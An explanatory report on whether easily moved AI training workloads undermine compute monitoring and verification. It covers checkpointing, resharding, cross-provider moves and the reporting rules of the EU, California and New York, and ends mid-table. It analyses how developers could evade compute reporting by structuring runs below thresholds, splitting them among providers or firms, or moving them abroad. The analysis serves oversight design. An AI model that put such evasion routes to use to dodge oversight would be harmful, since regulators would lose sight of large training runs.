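# Does easy portability of AI workloads undermine compute monitoring and verification?

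## What compute monitoring counts and where it looks

Compute monitoring means overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking the computing power, or compute, that developers use to build it. Most proposals concentrate on the largest training runs. A training run is the whole computation in which a model learns from data, however many jobs, sites or suppliers it uses. The company that supplies the machines sees individual workloads, which are the computing jobs its customers submit. One training run may consist of many workloads.

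A workload's portability is how easily it can move between machines. A developer can package training software so that it runs the same way on different machines, pause a run, and resume it elsewhere from a saved copy of the half-trained model. Whether portability undermines compute monitoring depends on what a scheme counts and where it collects that information, and schemes differ a good deal on both.

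### Why compute became something to monitor

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and ordinary computers are too slow to do them. Developers instead use AI chips, which are processors designed to do many of these calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own chips. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. The chips are kept in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling to run them.

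A cloud provider runs data centres and rents out the machines in them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that their parent companies own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" for both kinds of supplier, so that a company cannot avoid monitoring by calling its usage internal.

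The case for monitoring compute comes mainly from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to an AI model. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and nobody has a good measure of talent. Chips are physical objects, and while one user's job occupies a chip, another's can't run on it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that the other inputs are not.

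Large training runs are detectable because they need large sites. By one calculation, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so finding a data centre doesn't show that it is being used for a training run.

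Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse a user or cut one off. That works less well when the chip itself goes astray. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. (An H100-equivalent expresses any mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.)

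Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and each type has a known speed. The fourth property, which supports the other three, is that very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chip design is less concentrated, with Nvidia accounting for a little over 66% of AI computing capacity in late 2025. Huawei's chips, about 6% of the year's units, come from a separate manufacturing chain.

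Counting compute is useful only if compute tracks something regulators care about. Sastry and colleagues base that link on scaling laws, which describe how models improve in a regular way as developers use more compute. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute is still a rough proxy for capability and risk, because a narrow military model might be dangerous even with little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

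### How to count a training run

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is a total, such as 10^26 FLOP, and the usual estimate of that total is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

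*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the 6 comes from. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so passing a token through the model takes about 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token and 6ND for the whole dataset.

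The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes enough about its V4-Pro model to try this out. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only 49 billion of them for any one token, so N is 49 billion. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the training data as 33 trillion tokens. Then

C = 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

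Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 33 times too much. The formula also leaves out some of the compute used in training. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, adds a term for the compute needed to relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. The formula also excludes the further training DeepSeek gave V4-Pro after this main stage. These omissions matter because the estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is just under the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

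The total also shows why training takes so many chips. An Nvidia A100, an older chip, does about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At full speed, one A100 would need about a thousand years for V4-Pro's main training stage, and 10,000 would need a little over five weeks. Real runs never reach full speed, so the training would take longer in practice. The largest known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, was far larger, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers often don't publish such figures, so even larger runs may well have gone uncounted.

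The developer knows N and D, but a cloud provider normally doesn't. The provider does know how many chips a customer used, what type they were and how long they were used, so it can make its own estimate.

### Five things a scheme can watch

The most readily available source of information is the customer's account with a provider. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 AI chips through one account for three months. The provider's billing system records this whether or not a regulator asks, and Heim and colleagues argue that such ordinary business records already provide much of the evidence needed to tell what kind of workload a customer ran and how much compute it used. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider establishes who the customer is and who owns or controls it, ties the account to a real company.

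A scheme can instead monitor the developer as a legal entity, which may hold accounts with several providers. Such a scheme requires a developer to tell the government when it plans a training run above a set size. US developers had this duty under Executive Order 14110 from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025.

Monitors can also observe data centre buildings. Satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, show rows of cooling equipment around the halls. Epoch AI uses such images and public permits to estimate the capacity of large sites. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 13 US data centres it tracked held, as of late 2025, about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered in recent years, so most of the world's capacity lay outside this public record. Epoch AI adds that outsiders often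 do not know who is using the compute in a finished site.

A chip registry is an official list of who holds which advanced chips and where. An entry might show that a company received 1,000 chips at a named site and later sold 200 of them. More ambitious designs would have the chip itself count its operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that this still requires research and development.

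The last of the five is the training record, the developer's own account of the data, code and settings it used, with copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier might pick two consecutive copies, rerun the training between them and check that the first leads to the second. The training record is the only one that provides evidence of how the developer trained the model as well as how much compute it used. It is also the most intrusive. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider cannot confirm details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data.

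### Noticing a run and confirming a declaration

Oversight includes both monitoring and verification. Monitoring means noticing that a run is happening or has happened. For example, a provider might see that an unfamiliar account has used enough chip-hours for a 10^25 FLOP run. Verification means confirming what someone has declared about a run, as when a developer declares 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and an inspector compares the figure with the provider's records. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability to check claims about how an AI system came about, what it can do and how safe it is.

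A scheme can be good at monitoring and useless for verification, or the reverse. Verification checks what a developer has declared, so it cannot catch a developer who declares nothing. Monitoring can reveal a large job without showing whether it was training, or which model was trained. Existing rules are weak on verification. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

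### Four ways a workload can move

"Moving a workload" covers several quite different events, and a scheme that copes with one may fail at the next.

| Move | What usually stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| To another cluster of the same provider | The account, the provider, often the type of chip | The machines, perhaps the building |
| To another provider with the same chips | The developer, the type of chip, most of the software | The account, the building, the company that keeps the records |
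| To another maker's chips | The developer, possibly the provider | The type of chip, the low-level software, the technical readings that the job produces |
| To another country | The developer, possibly the provider | The building, the authority that can demand records |

Changing cloud providers can also mean changing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Google mostly runs its own chips, Amazon deploys its Trainium line, and Microsoft relies mainly on Nvidia.

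A training run can also use several sites at once without moving between them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre. With newer low-communication training methods, sites exchange updates rarely enough to use ordinary network links. Multi-site training is therefore not in itself a sign of an attempt to evade monitoring, which makes evasive runs harder to identify.

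### The two main answers

Sceptics argue that portable workloads make these schemes ineffective. A reporting threshold, the amount of compute above which a duty applies, is of little use if a developer can divide a run so that each part stays below it, a practice known as structuring. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that many proposals assume frontier training needs large, detectable clusters, while new methods could let developers use scattered machines instead. He recommends countermeasures, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing to guard against evasion, and does not conclude that monitoring is hopeless. The sceptics' second argument is about location. Even Heim and colleagues, who favour oversight through providers, warn that AI work may migrate to countries with laxer rules unless many governments adopt the scheme.

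Defenders answer that a large run still needs scarce chips, large sites and a few suppliers, wherever the developer puts it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, which leaves few sets of records to compare. They aim to slow evasion rather than make it impossible. A developer wants its model within about 18 months, they reason, so stretching a secret run to three years or more is enough, because the frontier will have moved on by then. They also assume that providers report large workloads to one another or to a central body, which they acknowledge happens only in part today. Kryś and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' case on detection but expect compute to remain important, because the new training methods change where the chips can be located without reducing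 the number a run needs.

The disagreement is partly about the size of the training runs being monitored. If V4-Pro's main training stage had lasted as long as Grok 4's run and used its chips as efficiently, it would have needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Grok 4's 100,000. Presumably many more companies can supply 2,000 such chips than 100,000, so the defenders' argument that there are only a handful of suppliers is much stronger at the frontier than near a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The sceptics' argument is also incomplete, because moving or dividing a run does not by itself let a developer escape every record of it. The work still occupies chips in somebody's building, and somebody still pays for them.

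## How easily a training run can be moved

To move a half-finished training run, a developer packages the software, finds free chips, saves the model, copies it to the new site, divides it among the new chips and restarts. Engineers built the tools for these steps mostly to cope with broken machines and save money, and they routinely use them in training. The tools work well within one data centre or provider, but they help less when the developer changes providers and much less when it switches to another maker's chips.

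### Packaging the software and finding chips

A container packages a program with the software it needs, so that the program runs the same way on different machines. For a training run, the container holds the training code, its settings and the supporting libraries.

The GPU driver, the low-level software through which the operating system controls the chip, is part of the host machine, not the container. Nvidia's instructions for its container toolkit require users to install the driver on the host, but not the toolkit for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which can travel inside the container. According to Nvidia's *CUDA Compatibility*, a program still needs a CUDA-capable GPU and a driver compatible with the version of CUDA that its developer used. This is a small obstacle when moving between two providers that both rent out recent Nvidia machines.

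The network is a larger obstacle to moving a training run. Chips in the same server usually exchange data much faster than chips in different servers, so developers keep the parts of a model that communicate most on chips that are close together. A software container doesn't include the old site's wiring, so the same code may run more slowly at a site with a different layout until engineers retune it.

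An orchestrator is software that places, starts, stops and moves containers across machines or clouds. The developer states the type and number of chips it wants, and the orchestrator looks for a place that has them. It can only find capacity that somebody is offering, which is an important limit for large runs.

### Saving the model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training from which training can resume. It has to include the model's parameters and the running averages that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, keeps for each of them. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's checkpointing system, also lists the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the state of the data loader, the software that feeds training data to the model. Without the data loader's position, a resumed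 run could skip some data or train on some of it twice. The checkpoint doesn't contain the training data itself, which the developer has to move separately.

Saving a checkpoint barely interrupts training. When ByteDance trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, each save took 51 seconds in all but stopped training for only about 0.6 seconds, because the rest of the writing happened in the background. Loading a checkpoint took a little over two minutes.

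Developers save a training run's progress often because large runs fail often. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) cites the training of Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter version on 16,000 GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A monitor therefore can't infer from a pause and a restart that a run has moved.

CRIUgpu takes a snapshot of a whole container, including the contents of GPU memory, and needs no special support in the training code. But it can restore the snapshot only on the same number and type of GPUs, so a snapshot from a server with four A100s will not start on one with eight. The 2025 version also worked only within a single server. Developers of large runs therefore depend on the checkpoints that their own training software writes.

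### Dividing the model among a different number of chips

A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so training software splits it into shards and gives each GPU one. The software can put different layers on different GPUs, split a single layer across several, or do both. It usually also runs several copies of the model on different data. Traditionally, each GPU saved its own shard, so a checkpoint from eight GPUs could be loaded only onto eight GPUs with the same arrangement, and a developer that could get only six could not resume training from it.

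Dividing the saved model anew is called resharding. Converting directly between any two of N ways of arranging a model would take N × (N − 1) separate converters. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by converting through a common format. The GPUs save their shards as usual, and the software converts them only if the arrangement changes, so the method adds no overhead to ordinary saving. To convert them, the software joins the fragments of each parameter, removes any padding and stores three 32-bit values per parameter: the weight and the optimiser's two running averages. It then works out which part each new GPU needs and loads it.

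Lian and colleagues report that developers used the method for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and for Microsoft's Phi-3. They mainly consider changes in the number of GPUs. Training can resume on a different number without loss of quality, but switching to another maker's chips is a much bigger change.

ByteCheckpoint redivides a saved model among GPUs while loading it. ByteDance's engineers previously ran a separate conversion job each time, which delayed training by about 31 minutes on average. With ByteCheckpoint, moving a 70-billion-parameter model from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800 took just under seven minutes, and moving it from 4,800 to 2,400 took about two. The model and optimiser accounted for only about a minute each time, and most of the rest was spent dividing up the data loader's state.

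Wan and colleagues also found that developers on ByteDance's platform resharded checkpoints 1,870 times in six months, or about ten times a day, to resume pre-training, the main stage of a training run. Developers resharded another 13,080 times to move a model from one stage of training to the next, and 19,844 times to evaluate one. They typically resharded a resumed run because engineers had removed faulty machines, a team's GPU allowance had changed, or someone wanted to try different settings.

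These counts are good evidence that changing the number of chips mid-run is routine, so a scheme that treated such a change as suspicious would raise alarms constantly. They are weak evidence about changing providers, because all of the jobs ran on one company's platform. The counts also don't separate the largest runs from small ones.

### Restarting

After loading the checkpoint, the new machines have to start their programs, connect to one another and warm up. *LiveR* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) measured a restart on 32 GPUs at 127 seconds, including 55 to load the checkpoint and 70 to set up the machines. In its simulation, restarting a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs took 565 seconds. Faster storage shortens only the loading. The simulated delay grew with the size of the cluster, so a frontier run would probably take even longer to restart.

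LiveR avoids most of this wait. The old group of GPUs keeps training while the new group prepares, and the model then passes directly from one to the other. Training paused for two to six seconds in the tests on 32 GPUs and for 11 seconds in the large simulation. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that sends the model directly from GPU to GPU. It cut the overhead of a move by a factor of 2.33 to 6.37 compared with methods that go through a checkpoint.

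Both systems rely on fast links between the old chips and the new ones, and LiveR also needs advance warning of the change. They therefore speed up moves within a data centre, where one provider's records cover both sets of chips. They do little to help a developer move a run to another company, because the developer still has to save the run, copy it and reload it.

Checkpoint-based tools have improved too. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes WeChat-YATT, which tries to save an extra checkpoint when other services need the machines back and can resume on a cluster with a different number of GPUs. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) describes AutoHet, which saves each model layer separately so that training can continue after the mix of GPU types changes.

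### Software that moves jobs to cheaper regions

If a training run is easy enough to move, a developer can move it just to save money. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) built SkyNomad, a system that does this automatically. It uses spot instances, which are spare machines that a cloud provider rents out at a third to a tenth of the normal price but can take back at any time. Their price and availability differ between regions, the areas in which a provider groups its data centres, so SkyNomad moves a job from region to region to keep it running on spot instances.

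Every two hours it tests each region by requesting a machine and shutting it down again at once. From the results it estimates how long a machine there would last before the provider reclaimed it. It then gives each region a score:

U = V × (L − d)/L − C − E/L

Here V is the value of an hour's progress, L is the number of hours the machine is expected to last, d is the restart delay, C is the hourly price and E is the one-off cost of copying the checkpoint. V rises when the job falls behind schedule. SkyNomad tries the regions in order of score and moves to the first one that scores higher than its current position and has a machine free. If no region scores above zero, it waits, or pays full price for an ordinary machine if waiting would endanger the deadline.

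In one test, the provider reclaimed a job's machine after 5.6 hours. An hour of progress was then worth about $2.60, or $2.50 after allowing for a six-minute restart. A machine in another region cost $1.81 an hour and was expected to last four hours. Copying the checkpoint there would cost $2, or $0.50 an hour over those four hours. The total of $2.31 an hour was below $2.50, so SkyNomad moved the job.

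In tests on Amazon's cloud, existing systems cost 1.25 to 3.96 times as much as SkyNomad. SkyNomad was 47 to 69% cheaper than staying in an average region, but only 10 to 55% cheaper than staying in the best one, which a user couldn't have identified in advance. Li and colleagues put the delay for starting or restarting a 14-billion-parameter job on eight GPUs at 5 to 10 minutes. Moving data out of a region cost $0.02 to $0.14 per gigabyte, depending on the region.

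These jobs were far smaller than a frontier run. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of 4 and 14 billion parameters on four to eight GPUs for about 30 hours, whereas training Grok 4 used about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 14-billion-parameter job's checkpoint was 500 GB, and copying it between regions cost enough that SkyNomad mostly kept the job in one region.

Frontier checkpoints are large, but the fee for moving one is a tiny share of the total bill. The fee depends on the size of the checkpoint, while the hourly bill depends on the number of chips, which grows much faster. A trillion-parameter model might have a checkpoint 32 times as large as the 500 GB one and train on 12,500 times as many chips.

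The supply of spare machines does not scale to large training runs. Li and colleagues tracked groups of just 16 H100s in 13 zones of Google's cloud, and some zones rarely had 16 free. In the eight zones for which they give details, the median time before Google took back at least one of the 16 ranged from under an hour to more than 20 hours. Nobody could count on finding 2,000 chips that way, let alone 100,000. SkyNomad also works only within a single provider, and Li and colleagues leave moves between providers to future work. Their results show that automatic relocation is practical and profitable for small jobs, but a frontier run could not rely on spot instances.

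### Moving a trillion-parameter model

Suppose a developer wants to move a model with one trillion parameters and that the checkpoint takes 16 bytes per parameter. Twelve of those bytes are the three 32-bit values in a universal checkpoint. The other four allow for lower-precision copies of the weights and gradients, which not every developer saves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the 12 bytes and arrives at 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. With 16 bytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second between the sites:

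Size: 10^12 × 16 bytes = 16 TB

Time: (16 × 10^12 × 8 bits) ÷ (10^11 bits per second) = 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes

Fee: 16,000 GB × $0.02 to $0.14 = $320 to $2,240

Li and colleagues found these fees for moves between regions of one provider. List prices for sending data out of a provider's cloud are similar. *Cloud Egress, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists $0.09 per gigabyte for Virginia and $0.12 for Singapore, which would make the fee $1,440 or $1,920.

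A real checkpoint could be larger. SkyNomad moved 500 GB for a 14-billion-parameter model, or about 36 bytes per parameter, because the checkpoint included replicated data. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint would be 36 TB and take 48 minutes to move. Mixture-of-experts models also have large checkpoints relative to their training compute, because their inactive parameters have to be moved too. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its checkpoint would be about 26 TB at 16 bytes per parameter.

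Moving a training run costs little compared with the run itself. Stoyanov and colleagues give a cumulative figure of 39.3 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, that is about $79 million, roughly 35,000 times the highest transfer fee in the example. Leaving 16,000 GPUs idle for the 21 minutes of copying would cost about $11,000, which is more than the transfer fee. Ten such moves, including fees, would cost less than 0.2% as much as the run. The cost of copying checkpoints would not deter a developer who wanted to divide a run among several providers.

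### What slows a large move

The training data is bigger than the checkpoint. At four bytes per token, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take up about 132 TB. Copying them over the same connection would take almost three hours and cost between $2,640 and $18,480. Images and video would take up far more. But the dataset hardly changes during a run, so a developer can copy it in advance or keep a second copy at the new site from the start.

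Finding chips is much harder than moving the checkpoint. If fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, as Seferis and Fist assume, a developer has few alternatives, and most of those providers' large clusters will already be rented. Customers who reserve a large cluster usually commit to a fixed term and may have to keep paying if they leave early. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day. A developer that paid for both its old and new clusters for a week would spend almost $34 million on the unused one, about 15,000 times the highest fee for moving the checkpoint.

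It would need some of that week. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the Llama 3.1 run, and a new cluster has its own faulty parts, which engineers have to find and replace. They also have to adjust how the model is divided to suit the new network, and check that training continues as before.

### Changing to another maker's chips

The numbers in a checkpoint aren't tied to one maker's chips, since a 32-bit weight has the same value whether it came from an Nvidia GPU or a Google chip. The training software is harder to move. A container built for CUDA needs an Nvidia GPU, and the fastest parts of a training program are often routines that engineers wrote for one type of chip. To switch to another maker's chips, a developer has to replace those routines, tune the new ones and check that small numerical differences between the chips don't disrupt training.

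The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. DeepSeek is a very capable developer and had Huawei's help, so the report is strong evidence that switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips was hard in 2025. It is weaker evidence about today, because Huawei has had more than a year to improve its chips and software.

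Other companies use several kinds of chip. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Such a laboratory has already paid for software that works on each, so its next switch should be much cheaper than its first. But Anthropic's statement does not show that it moves half-finished runs between kinds of chip, since a laboratory could train one model entirely on TPUs and use its GPUs for something else.

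Changing chips is very hard for a company that has only ever used Nvidia hardware, but it may not be very hard for the largest laboratories, whose runs matter most to a regulator.

### The EU's rules on switching providers

The EU is making it cheaper to leave a cloud provider. Its Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Providers may currently charge customers for the direct costs of a switch. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. The ban covers moves to another provider and to the customer's own machines, and it includes egress charges, the fees for taking data out of a cloud.

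The ban would save a frontier developer little. In the trillion-parameter example, it would remove a fee of at most $2,240, plus up to about $18,000 for a dataset the size of V4-Pro's. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that ending these fees does little for competition among cloud providers in general. According to TechRound, Amazon and Google already offer departing customers some free transfers, but they have to apply and wait for approval.

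The larger costs remain, because the Act's definition of switching charges excludes standard service fees and early termination penalties, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Neither the European Commission nor the Council has settled whether a customer can leave a fixed-term contract early or can only insist on taking its data elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. For a developer with a long lease on a large cluster, far more money depends on the answer than on egress fees.

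Providers may still charge at cost for transferring data between clouds that a customer uses in parallel, according to A-Team Insight. A developer that moved once from one provider to another would pay nothing for the transfer, but one that trained on both at the same time could be billed.

The rules may change again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would exempt some older, custom-made services from most of the switching duties. According to Taylor Wessing, the exemption would not cover infrastructure services, the category that includes renting machines. The Council of the EU agreed its position on the package in October 2026, but the amendments were not yet law then.

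The Act probably affects monitoring mainly by making changes of provider more routine. European law now protects a customer's right to switch, so a monitoring scheme in the EU has to follow a training run to its new provider. It can't treat the switch itself as suspicious or make customers ask permission for it.

### Rating the four moves

The measurements cited here come from clusters of at most 8,960 GPUs, so the ratings below for a run on about 100,000 chips are estimates. They assume that the developer plans the move and copies the training data in advance.

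| Move | Cost | Delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another cluster of the same provider | Low | Probably under two hours if the cluster is ready | The provider needs a second free cluster of similar size |
| To another provider with the same chips | Low for the transfer, high if the developer pays for two clusters | Days to weeks if the cluster is ready, months if it isn't | Scarce capacity and fixed-term contracts |
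| To another maker's chips | High for a first switch, moderate for a laboratory that already uses both | Weeks to months, with some risk of failure | Rewriting and retuning the software |
| To another country | Low with the same provider and chips, otherwise as in the rows above | About the same as for a domestic move of the same kind | Few countries have clusters of this size |

The ratings change for smaller runs. At the same assumed price, the 2,000 or so chips for a run like V4-Pro's cost $96,000 a day, so paying for a second cluster for a week would add less than $700,000. With more suppliers to choose from, a developer might also find a new cluster in days. Changing providers is therefore much more realistic for runs near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP than for the largest runs.

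## Deciding what compute to count and who must report it

When a developer changes cloud providers halfway through a training run, each provider has records of only half the run. Whether that hides anything from a regulator depends largely on how the reporting rule is worded. Switching providers makes no difference if the developer has to report the total compute used to train a model, because the total is the same wherever the training took place. But if each cloud provider has to report the large workloads it hosts, the count restarts with every new provider.

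The EU, California and New York all put the reporting duty on the developer. This addresses portability on paper, but it can leave the developer as the only party that knows the total compute used.

### The EU counts compute over a model's whole life

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. (The Act's term for this company is the "provider" of the model, which has nothing to do with cloud providers.)

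The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life and count compute from any later work on it by the developer, or by someone acting for the developer, towards the same model. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that isn't public, even samples the developer throws away. A developer that starts from existing weights has to add the compute that produced them. The count doesn't depend on who owns the machines, so the earlier compute still counts when a checkpoint moves to another cloud.

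Developers can work from the model's design, as in the 6ND formula, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed it reached. If the number of chips changes during the run, or the run moves to a new provider, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

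Cumulative counting can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, would pass 10^25 FLOP with further training that used just 4% as much compute as its main training stage.

A developer has to estimate its total compute before pre-training begins to find out whether it must notify. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts then. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, which gives an inspector a specific number to check.

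The number can understate the compute a model took. Developers may leave out compute for evaluations, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data. They may also leave out the training of a parent model that they distil into a smaller one, which learns from the parent's outputs. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, so an honest estimate just below 10^25 FLOP could describe a model that took almost 1.3 × 10^25.

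Under these guidelines, moving a model's development to another company affects reporting duties more than moving it to another cloud. A separate firm that modifies another firm's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unconnected firm adds 2.9 × 10^24. The resulting model has used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither firm has to notify anyone under this criterion. The criterion is only indicative, though, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even below the threshold, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

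Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### California and New York don't require a compute figure

California's threshold is ten times as high. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, so the law still covers it if it pauses at 9 × 10^25 operations to change providers.

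But none of the reports the law requires has to state how much compute a model took. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

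New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same definition of a frontier model. Large developers must register by that date, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires them to give their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but again no compute figure. But the state office in charge can add reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for a compute figure without a new law.

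The original RAISE Act was closer to compute monitoring. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act has no cost test and defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An auditor can check revenue as easily as compute costs, but revenue has little to do with the size of a training run. A start-up that earned less than $500 million could pay for a very large run with investors' money and not have to register in New York. It would still owe transparency and incident reports in California, but the fines in California's law apply only to large developers.

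The two laws' definitions also differ in a way that matters if several companies share a run. In New York, a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that deliberately divide a run among themselves probably count as one developer. California's definitions lack this wording. They combine affiliates' revenue but don't expressly combine their compute.

Federal action could still overturn either law. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's attorney general nonetheless announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York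 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

### Executive Order 14110

The US federal government briefly required both AI developers and hardware owners to report to it. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including who held the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

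Ansari gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second with networking of 100 Gbit/s, which matches the order. The 300 Gbit/s figure in some accounts comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to detail the reporting duties. At the H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose duties for cloud providers. Under its proposal of January 2024, US providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not made either proposal final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. (Foreign customers are also the concern of a November 2026 US rule on remote access.)

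The order required providers that owned very large clusters to report the hardware, but the duty to report what customers trained on it never took effect. Ansari regards the order as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, which seems too generous.

### One run at three providers

Suppose an American developer with revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it in the EU, California and New York. It trains the model in three stages and rents 30,000 H100s from a different provider for each. If the chips reach half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its own worked examples, the stages look like this:

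| Provider | Compute | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 62 days |
| B | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 55 days |
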